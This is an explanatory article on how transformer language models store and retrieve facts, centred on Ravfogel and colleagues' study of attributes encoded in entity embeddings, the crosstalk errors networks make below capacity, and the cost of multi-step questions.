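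When a model learns new facts, most of the change is in the MLP layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model learned 94% of the new facts when they trained only these layers, with 78% accuracy on the old ones, but learned only 1% when they trained only the attention layers, with 93% accuracy on the old ones. But retrieval also involves attention. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT, two methods that edit facts by changing MLP matrices, exploit attention instead of replacing the stored association. A mask trained on a few edits could recover the original answers for other edited facts.

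### Facts in the embeddings

A model can also store facts in the entities' vectors, so that the MLP only has to select the right fact. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement with N subjects and R relations, such as birthplace and occupation. Each relation randomly pairs every subject with a different attribute from a shared set of N. The network receives a subject and a relation and must give the attribute.

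In this construction, a subject's embedding is the sum of the codes for its R attributes, each written in its own block of coordinates. Suppose Marie Curie's birthplace, Warsaw, has the code (1, 1) and her occupation, physicist, has the code (1, −1). Her embedding is then (1, 1, 1, −1, 0). The last coordinate is reserved for the relation. If "occupation" is relation 2, its embedding is (0, 0, 0, 0, 2). Attention adds the two embeddings, giving (1, 1, 1, −1, 2).

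The MLP then erases every block except the second. For each block, it calculates a penalty that is 0 if the block's number matches the last coordinate and at least 2 otherwise. It replaces each entry x of the block with

ReLU(x − penalty) − ReLU(−x − penalty)

This equals x when the penalty is 0, and it equals 0 when the penalty is 2 or more, because x is either 1 or −1. Adding the blocks leaves (1, −1), the code for "physicist", although the MLP contains no facts about Curie or anyone else.

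Codes with 6 log₂N entries are long enough to keep the inner product of any two different codes to at most three quarters of a code's inner product with itself, so the right attribute always gets the highest score. The construction therefore needs 6R log₂N + 1 dimensions, or 1,153 for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. The number of dimensions grows as R log N, as in compressed sensing with R active features out of NR possible ones. The total number of parameters is about the same as in the matrix account, because the embedding table has a row of this length for every subject.

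Networks trained by gradient descent needed far fewer dimensions than the proof allows. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and 2 to 16 relations, and all networks with at least 128 dimensions learned every fact. When the researchers fixed the entities' input embeddings at random values, so that the other weights had to store the facts, the networks needed 512 dimensions to learn the facts for 16 relations.

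The difference grows with the number of subjects, N. With 8 relations, the embedding dimension d needed for 95% accuracy grew with log N when the network could learn its embeddings. With frozen embeddings, d grew roughly in proportion to N if the MLP had 64 neurons, and to √N if it had 4d neurons. This is consistent with the MLP storing the facts, since its parameter count grows with d in the first case and d² in the second.

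Ravfogel and colleagues tested the structure of the trained networks by fitting a linear map from subject embeddings to attributes for each relation. In networks with enough capacity, these maps recovered the attributes of held-out subjects almost perfectly. With frozen embeddings, they performed at chance.

They then used the maps to make the smallest change to a network's internal representation of a subject that would replace one attribute. The network gave the new attribute when asked about the corresponding relation, and its answers about other relations stayed mostly the same. Random error in a map can spoil such a change, so they tried several versions of the map with different numbers of dimensions and reported the best result, which makes the method look somewhat cleaner.

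The strongest evidence comes from giving the network new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained network, randomly re-paired subjects and attributes, and calculated new subject embeddings from the linear maps. Without further training, the network correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. An MLP that had memorised the old pairs could not have done this. The same procedure gave near-chance accuracy for networks trained with frozen embeddings.

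### What happens below capacity

If the embedding has too few dimensions, the blocks for different relations have to overlap. A request for Curie's occupation should then also pick up her birthplace, so the network should sometimes answer with one of her other attributes. It might also confuse subjects or attributes with similar embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues tested these predictions by classifying every error of networks that were too small for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. They counted two entities as similar if one was among the other's ten nearest neighbours.

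| Embeddings | Dimensions | Accuracy | Right subject, wrong relation | Right relation, similar subject | Similar attribute | Median rank of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 16 | 3% | 41% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 114 |
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 36 |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 13 |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3 |
| Learned | 64 | 99% | 70% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2 |
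| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 124 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 7 |
| Random wrong answers | – | – | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% | about 2,048 |

The three error-type columns show shares of all errors. With 24, 32 and 48 learned dimensions, the predicted types account for 84 to 89% of errors, and most of these errors are attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation.

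At 48 dimensions, the right attribute typically ranked third even when the network was wrong. The network gave the right attribute an average probability of 36%, and the subject's 15 other attributes 34% in total. If the network had simply lost a fact, the right attribute would typically rank in the middle of the list, and the subject's other attributes would be no more likely than the thousands of remaining ones. The fact was therefore still present but mixed with others about the same subject, as expected from crosstalk.

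Networks with frozen embeddings make some of the same errors, which an associative memory can explain. If each key is the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector, and all these vectors have length 1 and are nearly orthogonal, two keys for the same subject have a cosine of about 0.5. The subject's other attributes therefore contribute to the output, which can produce an answer for the wrong relation. Keys that share a relation but not a subject overlap just as much, but their values include almost every attribute once, so they raise the readings for all attributes about equally. Wrong-relation errors are therefore evidence of crosstalk in general, but their much higher rate in networks with trained embeddings, at similar accuracy, suggests that those networks store facts in the embeddings.

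The experiment doesn't fully separate overlap from a weak selector. The MLP has four times as many neurons as the embedding has dimensions, so narrowing the embedding also shrinks the MLP, which may fail to distinguish the relations. Keeping the MLP wide while narrowing the embedding would help separate these causes. One could also measure the principal angles between the subspaces for different relations and check whether the network most often confuses relations whose subspaces have the smallest angles between them.

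### Why questions with several steps cost more

An embedding that contains a subject's own attributes is not enough to answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" The embedding of x contains the wife's code, but her mother's code is in the wife's embedding. The network can look up that embedding only if the wife appears as a token in the input.

Ravfogel and colleagues describe two ways to answer directly. The MLP can store every fact itself and look up one step per layer, which requires a width of order NR. Or the embedding of x can contain the final answer for each of the Rᵏ possible sequences of k relations, which requires a dimension of order Rᵏ log N. Writing the intermediate answer avoids both requirements, because the wife's name becomes a new input token whose embedding supplies the next set of attributes. The table compares the methods for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, ignoring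 constant factors.

| Method | Layers | Dimension, 2 steps | MLP width, 2 steps | Dimension, 4 steps | MLP width, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store every fact in the MLP | One per step | 18 | 65,536 | 20 | 65,536 |
| Store every final answer in the embedding | One per step | 3,074 | 3,072 | 786,436 | 786,432 |
| Write each intermediate answer | 1 | 194 | 192 | 196 | 192 |

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower bound for direct answers by counting how many different sets of facts a network with a given number of bits can represent. This bound is much weaker than the table might suggest. The part that depends on the number of steps is zero unless there are at least 2R²ᵏ subjects, which is 131,072 for 16 relations and two steps. There may therefore be a method that needs a smaller network than the two direct ones.

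In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, networks that wrote out the intermediate answers were nearly perfect, even with four steps and 16 relations. Networks that answered directly became much less accurate as the numbers of steps and relations grew. Lack of depth may explain part of the difference, because the direct networks had only one layer, while both direct constructions use one layer per step. The networks that wrote out the intermediate answers also received the correct ones during training.

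Writing out a step also stops crosstalk from carrying over to the next one. The network's output may be a mixture of several attributes, but the model outputs only one word, and that word's embedding contains none of the other attributes. But if the word is wrong, the next step starts from the wrong entity. With 95% accuracy at each step and independent errors, only 81% of four-step answers would be right. For pretrained models, the evidence that overlap causes failures on two-step questions is still mostly the correlation between angles and accuracy.

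### Tests on pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for attributes in the representations of real entities. They used five language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained a linear map from the activation at the entity's last token to the output vector of the answer's first token. They scored the maps by mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the right token ranks first in the vocabulary, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. The average at the best layer ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people.

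A repeat of the test used T-REx, a set of facts aligned with Wikipedia text, and included only facts that the models knew. The right token ranked first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. The results varied by relation, from about 85% for languages spoken down to 30–40% for places of birth.

Many attributes are therefore linearly readable from an entity's representation. This doesn't show that the model uses those directions, or that it stores each attribute separately. A map could learn to infer a person's language from the general style of their name, which is impossible with random facts. All the causal experiments used the small networks, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from pretrained models is only correlational.

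These tests also do not rule out storage in the MLP layers. For entities that are people, the score averaged 0.44 for the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, so the layers in between add information or make it easier to read. An early MLP layer could look up an entity's attributes in its weights, and a later layer could select the one needed to answer the question. This would combine the two accounts, and interference could arise at either stage.

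The link to factual errors in language models is also untested. Ravfogel and colleagues compare the errors of their small networks to hallucinations in which a model names the wrong country's capital. But those hallucinations have the right relation and the wrong subject, and such errors made up only about 3% of the total in the networks with 24 to 64 learned dimensions. A closer parallel would be a model that gives a scientist's birthplace when asked where she worked. A simple first test would be to count how often a language model's wrong answers are true of the same subject under another relation, although a model could also make such errors by misreading the question.
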